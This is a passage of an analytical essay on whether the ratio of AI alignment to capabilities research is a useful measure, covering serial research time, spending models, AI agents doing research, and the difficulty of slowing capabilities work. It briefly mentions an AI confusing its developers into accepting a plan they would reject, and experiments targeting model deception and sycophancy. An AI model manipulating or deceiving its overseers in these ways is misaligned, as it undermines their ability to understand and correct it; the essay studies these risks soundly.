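Guest and colleagues nevertheless advise governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Their main reason is that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems more useful, so public money might pay for work companies would have done anyway. This can reverse the ranking: if companies would have done nine-tenths of the leaky project without public funding, the funding adds only 0.98 units, slightly less than the clean project. Guest and colleagues also expect a funder with a large budget to run out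 of the cleanest opportunities and move on to projects with worse ratios.

All this requires some way to measure *a* and *g*. *my simple model for alignment vs capability* suggests counting "paths". A finding counts as a path if it is good enough to get a name and researchers later refer to it or someone applies it to a real system. An alignment finding that engineers use to shorten training, for example, counts as a capability path. Dividing the number of capability paths by the number of alignment paths gives a rough value for g/a. But this count gives minor improvements and major breakthroughs equal weight, and nobody can make it until others have used the research. It is therefore more useful for judging a research programme with a track record than for deciding whether to publish a new paper.

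### From a lower ratio to a better chance

To compare alignment work with other ways of doing good, people need to know how much a change in R improves the chance of a good outcome. In the forum model, things go well if R is below k. Its author suggested log-uniform beliefs about how much capabilities and safety research will be needed, and wrote that the chance of safe AGI then rises linearly with S/C. That seems wrong, because a log-uniform belief should make the chance rise linearly with the logarithm of S/C.

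The mathematics comes from work by Cotton-Barratt on problems whose difficulty people don't know even to within a factor of ten. The model treats a problem as unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold. A log-uniform belief spreads probability evenly over each doubling of the possible threshold, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that an effort of z is enough is

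log(z/x) / log(y/x)

so every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. This is also the pattern of diminishing returns that 80,000 Hours assumes.

The same reasoning applies to k, the highest R at which things still go well. Suppose k could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000. A log-uniform belief about k gives a different answer from the linear rule, which holds only if the threshold is equally likely to be at any value of S/C in the same range.

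| R | Chance of success, log-uniform belief | Chance of success, linear in S/C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 2% |
| 25 | 65% | 4% |
| 12.5 | 73% | 8% |

Each halving of R adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance under the log-uniform belief and doubles the chance under the linear rule. These figures are not forecasts, because the range for k is made up.

The error doesn't affect the break-even rule, which requires only that a lower R be better, but it greatly changes the value of one more researcher. With 1,000 people in alignment and 50,000 in capabilities, one more alignment researcher adds about 0.011 percentage points under the log-uniform belief and 0.002 under the linear rule.

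Under the log-uniform belief, doubling C lowers the chance of success by 7.5 points but leaves the value of the next alignment researcher unchanged, because that value depends only on S and the width of the range. Under the linear rule, doubling C halves the value of the next alignment researcher, and S makes no difference. More capabilities work doesn't make an additional alignment researcher more valuable in either model, so Leech's first claim, that the ratio matters for priorities, needs more support than he gives it. A small S can still justify giving alignment high priority.

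More capabilities work could make another alignment researcher more valuable if R were so low that alignment was nearly sure to succeed. The researcher would otherwise add almost nothing. With more capabilities work, the outcome would be less certain, and the researcher would be more likely to affect it. Another researcher would also add almost nothing if R were above every plausible value of k. Cotton-Barratt proposes the log-uniform belief only as a local approximation, so we can infer little from it about either extreme.

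It can also fail if people know something about the minimum work required. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will predictably take 1,000 units of effort. Less than 1,000 units can't be enough, so the chance of success doesn't rise steadily with each doubling of effort. Alignment might be like this if, for example, any solution required years of routine testing.

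These models count accumulated research, while the headcounts in the previous section measure how many people are working now. Suppose alignment researchers have done 5,000 person-years of work so far and 1,000 are active now. One more researcher raises this year's effort by 0.1%, but the total at the end of the year by only about 0.017%. The second figure gets closer to 0.1% the longer the person stays and the more of the field's research is still to come.

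## Is the ratio the right quantity to look at?

The models in the previous section add up years of research regardless of who does the work or when, so four hundred people working for one year count as much as forty people working for ten. This is reasonable for some research, but critics of the ratio think it is badly wrong for the most important part of alignment.

### Serial time

Some research takes a minimum amount of calendar time no matter how many people work on it. Alignment researchers call this serial time, and one of them used a toy model to explain why it matters. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. Four people can work on these in parallel, but each chunk still takes at least 25 years.

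Forty people could do all of this in exactly 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on everything else. Raising their number to 4,000 would cut R by a factor of 100, but the work would still take 25 years.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves a year to spare. A project would complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work, but its leakage would bring AGI forward by two years. AGI would then arrive after 24 years, a year before anyone could finish the long chunks, so the project would prevent alignment from being solved in time. Yet it passes both break-even rules. It completes 90% of the remaining alignment work and only about 8% of the remaining capabilities work. At 40 person-years a year, it also saves more than 22 years of alignment research while saving two years of capabilities research.

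The model's author was answering researchers who defend work that advances capabilities because it advances alignment more. The author thought most of them were using up scarce serial time to get parallel work done sooner. The author was more tolerant of leakage from theoretical research on minds and optimisation, partly because progress there is mostly serial.

The evidence for such long chunks comes from the history of mathematics and physics. The author doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Grothendieck did, without spending years reworking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts that only a new generation manages to replace. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years of work by thousands of people just before AGI won't be enough.

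One reply is that these examples all come from theory. Engineering is easier to divide among many people, which may be why technology has advanced so fast in wartime. A defender of the serial model answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone knows, many engineers could help. The two sides disagree mainly about how far along alignment is. Someone who expects improved versions of today's training methods to be enough has little reason to believe in a 25-year chunk of serial work.

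Another reply is that alignment may advance one step at a time, along with capabilities. Researchers might never have a complete theory, but they could develop methods good enough to align the next generation of systems, then use those systems to help align the generation after. This would replace the 25-year chunks with many short ones. Calendar time would still matter, because alignment has to stay ahead at every step, and faster capabilities research leaves less time for each. The commenter who proposed this thought that companies would probably have to agree not to build anything more powerful than they could align. Later steps may also bring new kinds of difficulty. An AI moderately smarter than its developers might confuse them into choosing a plan they would have rejected if they had understood it.

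Capabilities research may have serial and parallel parts too. If building AGI depends on a long serial part, leaked work on the parallel part won't bring AGI closer. But people who expect AGI to come from current methods without fundamentally new ideas have no reason to expect a long serial part.

The toy model's fatal result also depends on knowing that AGI is 26 years away. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 15, nobody could finish the serial work anyway. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years from now. The chance of finishing the serial work first is then 62.5%, and losing two years lowers it to 57.5%. The leaky project would still be a mistake if other people were certain to finish the parallel work in time. But if the parallel work has only a 50% chance of being ready and the project raises that to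 60%, the chance of finishing both parts rises from about 31% to 34.5%, assuming the two are independent. In that case, the project is worth the two-year loss.

The need for serial time is therefore a good reason not to treat all alignment work as equal, but parallel work may sometimes be worth delaying serial work for. The distinction is also hard to apply, because people may not know which work is serial until they have done a lot of the parallel research.

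### When a low ratio isn't enough

In the forum model, things go well if R is below some constant k. A commenter objected that even a hundred safety researchers for every capabilities researcher might be too few, because a hundred people could build something that kills everyone before 10,000 others found a way to prevent it. Safety research can also increase S without reducing the danger, for example when researchers show that a system is unsafe and a company builds it anyway.

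In the model, the objection is that k might be below 0.01. The earlier example ruled this out by assuming that k was between 1 and 10,000. If k could be as low as 0.0001, the chance of success at an R of 50 falls from 58% to 29% under the log-uniform belief, and each halving of R adds a little under 4 percentage points instead of 7.5. The objection is right that a low R doesn't guarantee safety, and taking it seriously makes alignment work look less valuable, but lowering R still raises the chance of success.

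In a discussion under a forum post about privacy in alignment research, one participant objected that just increasing alignment work relative to capabilities work isn't sufficient for survival. The participant thought a better version of the idea must exist but wasn't sure what it was. Another replied that the argument had been only that the world is better off if capabilities researchers start producing alignment results alongside their usual work, provided this doesn't speed that work up.

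The publication rule in the previous section relies on the assumption that units of alignment research can be added up, and that units of capabilities research can be too. The person who proposed the rule called this assumption dubious. Adding makes sense if each result brings completion closer by an amount that doesn't depend on the other results. It also makes sense if alignment consists of several separate obstacles, and removing one doesn't make the others easier. If there are ten such obstacles, all equally difficult, removing one is a tenth of the work.

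Much alignment research doesn't fit either description. Ten papers showing that a training method fails on ten similar tests are not ten times as useful as one. A good theory might make a hundred earlier experiments redundant, or explain their results for the first time. Counting units is most reliable for comparing projects of the same kind, such as two ways of detecting deception in a model, and much less reliable for judging how far the whole field has to go.

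For some people, R would be the wrong quantity even if the units did add up. In the discussion's example, someone who believes alignment is hopeless without an unforeseeable stroke of luck should want to delay all research for as long as possible, because more time makes such luck more likely.

### Alignment work that needs capable models

In the models so far, capabilities work is only a threat, but it also gives alignment researchers something to study. Researchers can mostly make sense of the pattern detectors in larger image-recognition networks trained on varied photographs, but not those in small networks trained on handwritten digits. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some alignment failures have no tests yet because they are new in the most advanced models, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone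 to write tests for them.

Some people conclude that capabilities research helps alignment by producing better models to study. Whether it does depends on timing. Suppose alignment researchers produce one unit of progress a year now and will produce three a year once a certain model exists. If the model is six years away and AGI is ten years away, they will produce 6 units before the model exists and 12 after, for a total of 18 before AGI. The table shows what happens if faster capabilities research changes these dates.

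| Change | Useful model arrives | AGI arrives | Alignment units before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | Year 10 | 18 |
| Both come a year sooner | Year 5 | Year 9 | 17 |
| Model a year sooner, AGI half a year sooner | Year 5 | Year 9.5 | 18.5 |
| Model a year sooner, AGI unchanged | Year 5 | Year 10 | 20 |

If everything comes a year sooner, researchers have the useful model for the same four years as before and lose a year of ordinary work. More generally, suppose a model makes researchers *m* times as productive. Bringing it forward by *d* years helps only if this brings AGI forward by less than

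d(1 − 1/m)

years. With *m* at 3 and *d* at one year, the limit is eight months.

Capabilities work might pass this test if it turns known ideas into working systems without adding new ones. Researchers would then have more time with systems resembling AGI before anyone built one far beyond human ability. One commenter guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Another asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people should bring forward the start of the period more than the end. Anyone who uses complementarity to defend capabilities work needs to answer that question.

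A safety-minded capabilities researcher might answer that everyone can pause once AGI is close. The serial-time model's author doubts there would be much time left by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish important ideas before they become cautious, and organisations are bad at keeping secrets. The many newcomers who would join alignment at that point also couldn't speed up the parts of the work that have to be done in sequence.

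Complementarity is a much stronger argument for giving alignment researchers access to models that companies have already built. Such access makes the researchers more productive without adding to C.

### How much to spend in total

R compares two efforts without showing whether either is large enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the total instead. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who can spend some income on lowering a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. The person chooses the spending, x, that maximises

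u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here y is income, u is the benefit of consuming whatever the person doesn't spend on safety, and δ(x) is the risk that remains. V is the value of the person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

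s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in safety spending, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American policymakers commonly value a life at $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1% for the risk. The product is 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of income would be worthwhile.

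The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In 33.1% of them it was zero, because the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline values stay the same.

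These figures give no weight to people who aren't born yet. Adding a future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 170 times the $1.85 billion in grants that Manifund listed for 2026. The comparison is rough because Jones's total would include spending on anything that lowers the risk, while the grant figure excludes companies' own spending on safety.

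Jones's calculation doesn't include capabilities work, C. It assumes that companies will develop AI and considers only how much to spend on making it less dangerous. More capabilities work changes the answer if it raises the risk or makes it arrive sooner. With five years to prepare instead of ten, the best yearly share rises slightly, from 15.8% to 16.9%, but total spending falls by nearly half and the remaining risk rises from 0.67% to 0.78%. On this account, capabilities work does harm by reducing the time left to prepare, and R doesn't measure that time.

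The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the model. The model assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and nobody has spent nearly enough to test this. The removable part also shrinks if some research has to be done in sequence, because money can't compress 25 years of sequential work into ten. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk instead of 50%, the best share to spend would fall to 5.9% of GDP. That is still enormous, so Jones's argument for spending more holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. But the argument is a poor guide to how much money the alignment field could use well next year, since funders already report more promising projects than people to work on them.

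### When AI systems do the research

AI agents could relieve the shortage of alignment researchers, but they could also speed up capabilities research. As they do more of the research, the number of people on each side becomes less informative than how companies divide the agents' labour. Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, describes one feedback loop in which capable AI systems help to build more capable ones, and another in which they help people to handle such systems safely. He is most frightened by the prospect of the capabilities loop running at full speed while safety still depends on slow, scarce human labour.

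In the toy model of serial time, the outcome depends on whether capabilities or alignment research speeds up first. At the current speed, AGI is 26 years away and alignment needs 25 years of work. Suppose AI agents make capabilities research ten times as fast today and do the same for alignment research two years later. AGI then arrives in 2.6 years. By then, alignment researchers have done two years of work at the old speed and the equivalent of six more at the new one, or 8 of the 25 years they need. If alignment speeds up today and capabilities two years later, alignment is ready after 2.5 years and AGI arrives after 4.4.

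One forecast is that AI will speed up capabilities research before safety research. Its author chose five areas of each and scored how easily AI could accelerate them. The scores reflected seven factors, including the length of tasks, the need for new insights and how easily researchers can tell whether something has worked. Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety areas 5.21, with alignment theory lowest at 4.04. Improvements to initial training scored unusually low for a capabilities area, at 5.37, because they need so much computing power that extra labour helps less.

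The author spent about a week on the forecast and combined personal judgements with those of three chatbots, so the numbers deserve little weight. But they do show that the forecast depends almost entirely on the claim that researchers can check capabilities progress more easily than safety progress. If the quality of feedback is left out, the two averages are almost equal, at 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety.

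Carlsmith points out that a lot of capabilities research consists of raising a number, such as a score on a coding test. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Some of it is closer to philosophy, where people can do little except think hard about whether an argument is right.

A commenter on the forecast expected the advantage to shrink. Once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new system is better will require longer tasks, so capabilities researchers will have to wait for results or find a quicker substitute. The commenter thought that many areas of alignment could keep using tasks that take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues are less optimistic. They warn that the harder alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than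 capability.

Chen and colleagues' own experiment shows what agents can do when feedback is good. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellows programme and Berkeley, gave agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to work on, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small model for about half an hour, and sharing their scores. The best method for each failure also reduced it on a test the agents had never seen.

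For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, and it isn't one, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more informative. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a person about $150.

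In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Cheap AI labour can evidently do some alignment research well, but the experiment covered only failures that people already knew how to measure.

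More AI labour could even be harmful where nobody can measure success reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone might produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. Counting such research in S would make R look better even though the danger had grown.

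Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records that outsiders can't check.

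The post also covers computing power, and Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. If the rest went to capabilities, R was about 16. Safety received about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research, which gives an R of about 7 on the same assumption. The difference may be because large training runs use a lot of computing power without much work by agents.

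The 12% is probably the better guide to how Anthropic divides AI labour, but a single week can't show whether the share is rising. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the largest models. A low share might therefore reflect how much computing power the experiments need as well as the company's priorities.

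These shares are rough, but they matter because there are so many agents. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time. If it divided them in the same proportions as its computing power, about 3,600 would have been doing safety work, compared with the 40 people that the 2025 headcount lists for the company. An agent isn't equivalent to a person, but a headcount that leaves out agents now misses a large part of the effort on both capabilities and safety.

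A company can also reassign agents much faster than it can retrain people. The forecaster suggests that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to start preparing now, for example by getting a clearer view of automated research inside companies. If that research later passed a threshold of severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of this policy would outweigh its drawbacks. Its effect on alignment would also depend on whether people could check the reassigned agents' work.

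## Why is capabilities work hard to reduce?

Halving capabilities work would lower its ratio to alignment work as much as doubling alignment work, so cutting it would be very valuable if anyone could do it. Leech wrote in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that reducing capabilities investment seemed prohibitively hard, but gave no reasons.

Whether Leech was right depends on what counts as a reduction. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts three things as slowing AI down. Progress could slow in general, as it would if funding fell. People and money could move from riskier work to other work. Or researchers could halt one category of work until they were confident it was safe. Leech wrote about investment, and only the first of these requires total investment to fall.

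Capabilities work is hard to reduce for four main reasons. An employer can replace a researcher who leaves, and progress depends on money and computing power as well as people. A company that slows down can lose ground to its rivals, and a lasting slowdown would need many companies and states to agree.

### When a researcher leaves

Suppose a capabilities researcher who would have stayed for five years resigns, and after six months the employer fills the post with someone 90% as productive. The resignation removes half a year of work plus a tenth of the remaining four and a half years, or 0.95 person-years, which is 19% of the five years it seemed to remove. The figure would be much higher if the researcher were one of the few people able to do the job, and lower if the employer had a queue of equally good applicants. The usual evidence that departing researchers are replaced is indirect.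 Capabilities jobs offer money and prestige, so people want them.

A discussion of serial time turned to a student who was considering a doctorate in machine learning but worried that it would require capabilities research. One participant thought the worry was misplaced, because the date of AGI depends on several large companies, universities all over the world, the Chinese government and progress in computing. The participant argued that OpenAI leaving the race would have a small but real effect, while one bright student staying out would have an effect of "about zero". A student who avoided every promising idea would also learn much less, in the years when learning matters most.

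Another participant objected that most people's expected effect on solving alignment is also about zero, and nobody takes that as a reason not to try. The student should compare the expected gains and harms of the doctorate, even if they are small. A student can also learn without much risk by reproducing published results or keeping a dangerous discovery private.

The first participant also guessed that if 20% of capabilities researchers left, progress would slow by only 5–10%, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and computing power drives about half of progress. If AGI is ten years away and the 20% is 20,000 people, their departure would delay AGI by 6 to 12 months, or 13 to 26 minutes per person. Each departure would therefore give a field of 600 alignment researchers a combined 130 to 260 more hours of work, equivalent to three to seven weeks for one person. If employers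 replaced four out of five people who left, the delay per departure would fall to three to five minutes.

The effect isn't zero, but a student who could do even one year of useful alignment research would achieve more by doing it than by staying out of capabilities. A mass departure from capabilities work could also do harm that the arithmetic leaves out. The same participant expected the researchers who remained to be the least worried about AI, with fewer colleagues to tell them when to start worrying.

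Replacement is less of a problem when an employer moves its own staff out of capabilities work, because it doesn't have to refill their posts. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. If 150 people moved and all of them counted as technical safety researchers, the number of such researchers would rise by a quarter from its 2025 level of 600. The number of capabilities researchers, which is guessed to be 220,000, would fall by less than 0.1%, though the loss would matter more than that if these engineers worked on the most advanced models.

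### When someone else would have made the discovery

Some researchers extend the replacement argument from people to ideas. They argue that making a discovery first does little harm if others would soon have made it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the alignment company Conjecture, disputes this in response to Paul Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano had argued that other techniques worked nearly as well, that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers account for only a small part of capabilities progress.

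Conjecture replied that few people work at the cutting edge, so even obvious ideas can go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon, and companies then began training models to use it. A commenter asked how Conjecture knew this delay had slowed progress "drastically". The question is fair, because the example shows only that the idea spread slowly.

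Conjecture also argued that early progress compounds. Its graph showed two exponential curves, one of which started slightly higher and reached dangerous AI much sooner. The commenter, who had worked on alignment at Berkeley and at DeepMind, pointed out that this "slight" increase was as much progress as everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. On an exponential curve, a discovery brings AGI forward by exactly as long as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

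For example, suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10%. AGI then arrives about seven weeks sooner, whether the discovery comes now or in five years. The commenter's rule also holds for growth faster than exponential, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level of capabilities reached.

The rule fails if the discovery also attracts people and money that would otherwise have come later. Conjecture's defender gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment, which at 20% growth a year is worth more than $12 billion after ten years. The commenter asked why the discovery would still be worth only $2 billion if someone made it later. That weakens the example, but an impressive demonstration can still bring investors in early.

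The two sides also disagreed about "overhangs", which are abilities that existing models have but nobody has noticed. Christiano thought that leaving them undiscovered would slow progress now and make it more abrupt later, when people realised they had underestimated AI. Conjecture replied that eliminating an overhang is the same as discovering a new capability, so it also brings AGI closer. Another commenter thought that eliminating an overhang is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly do so anyway and the earlier demonstration doesn't lead to extra investment or new insights. That seems right, and few discoveries meet both conditions.

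The critic was right about the graph. But Conjecture had a good point that small effects add up. If a hundred alignment researchers each bring AGI forward by a day and their discoveries don't overlap, AGI arrives more than three months sooner. The critic also noted that "others would have done it" only shows that the harm is small, so it can't justify pure capabilities work.

### When a company slows down

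The evidence for competition is better, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that this is "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said a shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

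Companies have a reason to exaggerate these costs, because a sacrifice makes them look responsible. Investors seemed unworried when the delay made headlines. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) suggests that slower development could improve profits. Most of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on things like training, research and free users, so a company that trains less can spend less, at least until a rival releases a better model.

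Grace used simple games to question whether AI is an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build, and each player who builds loses one unit by doing so. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either player builds, there is some probability that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. The table shows one player's average result. If neither player builds, both get zero.

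| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | You build, the other doesn't | Both build | The other builds, you don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

If the other player refrains, building yields 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. This is better than refraining when *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is better when *p* is below 90%. So whatever the other player does, building is better when there is no risk of catastrophe and worse when catastrophe is certain. At 50%, each player should do whatever the other does, so both could safely refrain if each trusted the other to do the same.

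Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the games show why people who agree about the incentives can disagree about racing. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% is in an arms race, but wouldn't be if they thought it was 60%. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A leader who believes that has much more reason to keep building than one who expects catastrophe.

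Racing isn't always the best choice, even when the risk of doom is low. In a more detailed model of Grace's, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The other side puts everything into capabilities and is more likely to use a victory badly, but half of your safety work also makes its AI safer. With Grace's numbers, your best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because getting the other side halfway to full safety is worth more than that chance.

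Competition can also spread caution. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which quotes this, says the effect is good but probably doesn't make up for the harm. Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, and this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

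### Money and chips

Capabilities work is hard to reduce by persuading researchers to leave, because companies have also committed enormous sums to data centres and chips, which remain when researchers go. Much of the money is borrowed. Világgazdaság puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. Of this, $279 billion is linked to the giants that run large cloud services and data centres, over two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. Borrowers have to repay the money, so they have a strong reason to keep the hardware in use.

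The same dependence also makes capabilities work vulnerable. Over three months, the extra interest lenders demand for default risk rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. If lenders lost confidence, capabilities work could shrink even if researchers' views stayed the same.

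Governments could also limit chips. Grace lists rules on producing and trading computing hardware among the ways to slow AI down. Such rules would need far fewer people to comply than a campaign to change researchers' career choices. Amodei supports three American bills meant to hold China back, including one on chip security, so restrictions on computing power already have support within the industry, at least when they target China.

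### Getting everyone to agree

If every company slowed at once, none would fall behind the others. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

An agreement between American companies would gain only limited time. Amodei thinks their models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research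 as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, Lifland would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Their disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. American companies could provide one more year by themselves, but not ten, even if the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, as *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* suggests.

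An agreement also has to be checkable. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. It has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the new one.

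Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators haven't received all of that access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition therefore makes an agreement to reduce capabilities work harder to verify as well as harder to reach.

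### Grace's case for trying

Grace complained that people who had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She didn't claim that slowing AI would be easy, but she wanted them to hold both projects to the same standard.

She argued that people often hold valuable technologies back, contrary to the objection that nobody can stop them. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, mostly without formal agreements between them. These cases show that restraint is possible, though the vaccine ban also shows that it can be a mistake.

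Some people told Grace that coordination would take something like a world government. She replied that people can also coordinate through shared norms, similar local laws or simply the same information. If a machine is likely to kill its builder, the builder has a reason not to build it even without a treaty. This argument is convincing if people agree about the danger, but the companies building the machines mostly think they can manage it.

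Grace was also more optimistic than her critics about persuasion. The median machine-learning researcher in one survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce "a decent slow-down". Some people feared that asking for restraint would turn AI researchers against the safety community. She answered that many of those researchers share its concerns, and that people outside the community could make the case for restraint instead.

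She pointed out to those who thought a delay of a year or two was too short to matter that safety research would continue in the meantime, and that politics and public opinion can change quickly. She was less sure how to answer people who think faster progress is safer because it avoids sudden jumps, and thought that argument could go either way.

Grace's weakest argument is that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, since badly designed rules slow things down all the time. Such rules could slow alignment research too. If they halved the speed of both kinds of work, the ratio R would stay the same and alignment would be no closer to finishing first.

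The recombinant DNA moratorium, one of Grace's examples, avoided this problem by naming particular experiments. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead, while some experiments remained off limits.

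Several things probably made this possible. The field was small, and the people asking for restraint were among those who would have done the experiments. They also proposed a way to resume. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to their grants, and few companies yet had money at stake. AI companies could likewise name particular training runs to pause, but they have far more to lose by waiting.

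Grace also describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany around the start of the Second World War. Some sent their papers to journals to establish that they had been first, but asked for publication to be delayed. This removed one reason to race, since a scientist could keep a result secret and still get credit for it later. The same arrangement would do less to reduce a company's incentive to race, because the company wants the revenue from a new model as well as the credit.

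### What companies gave up in 2026

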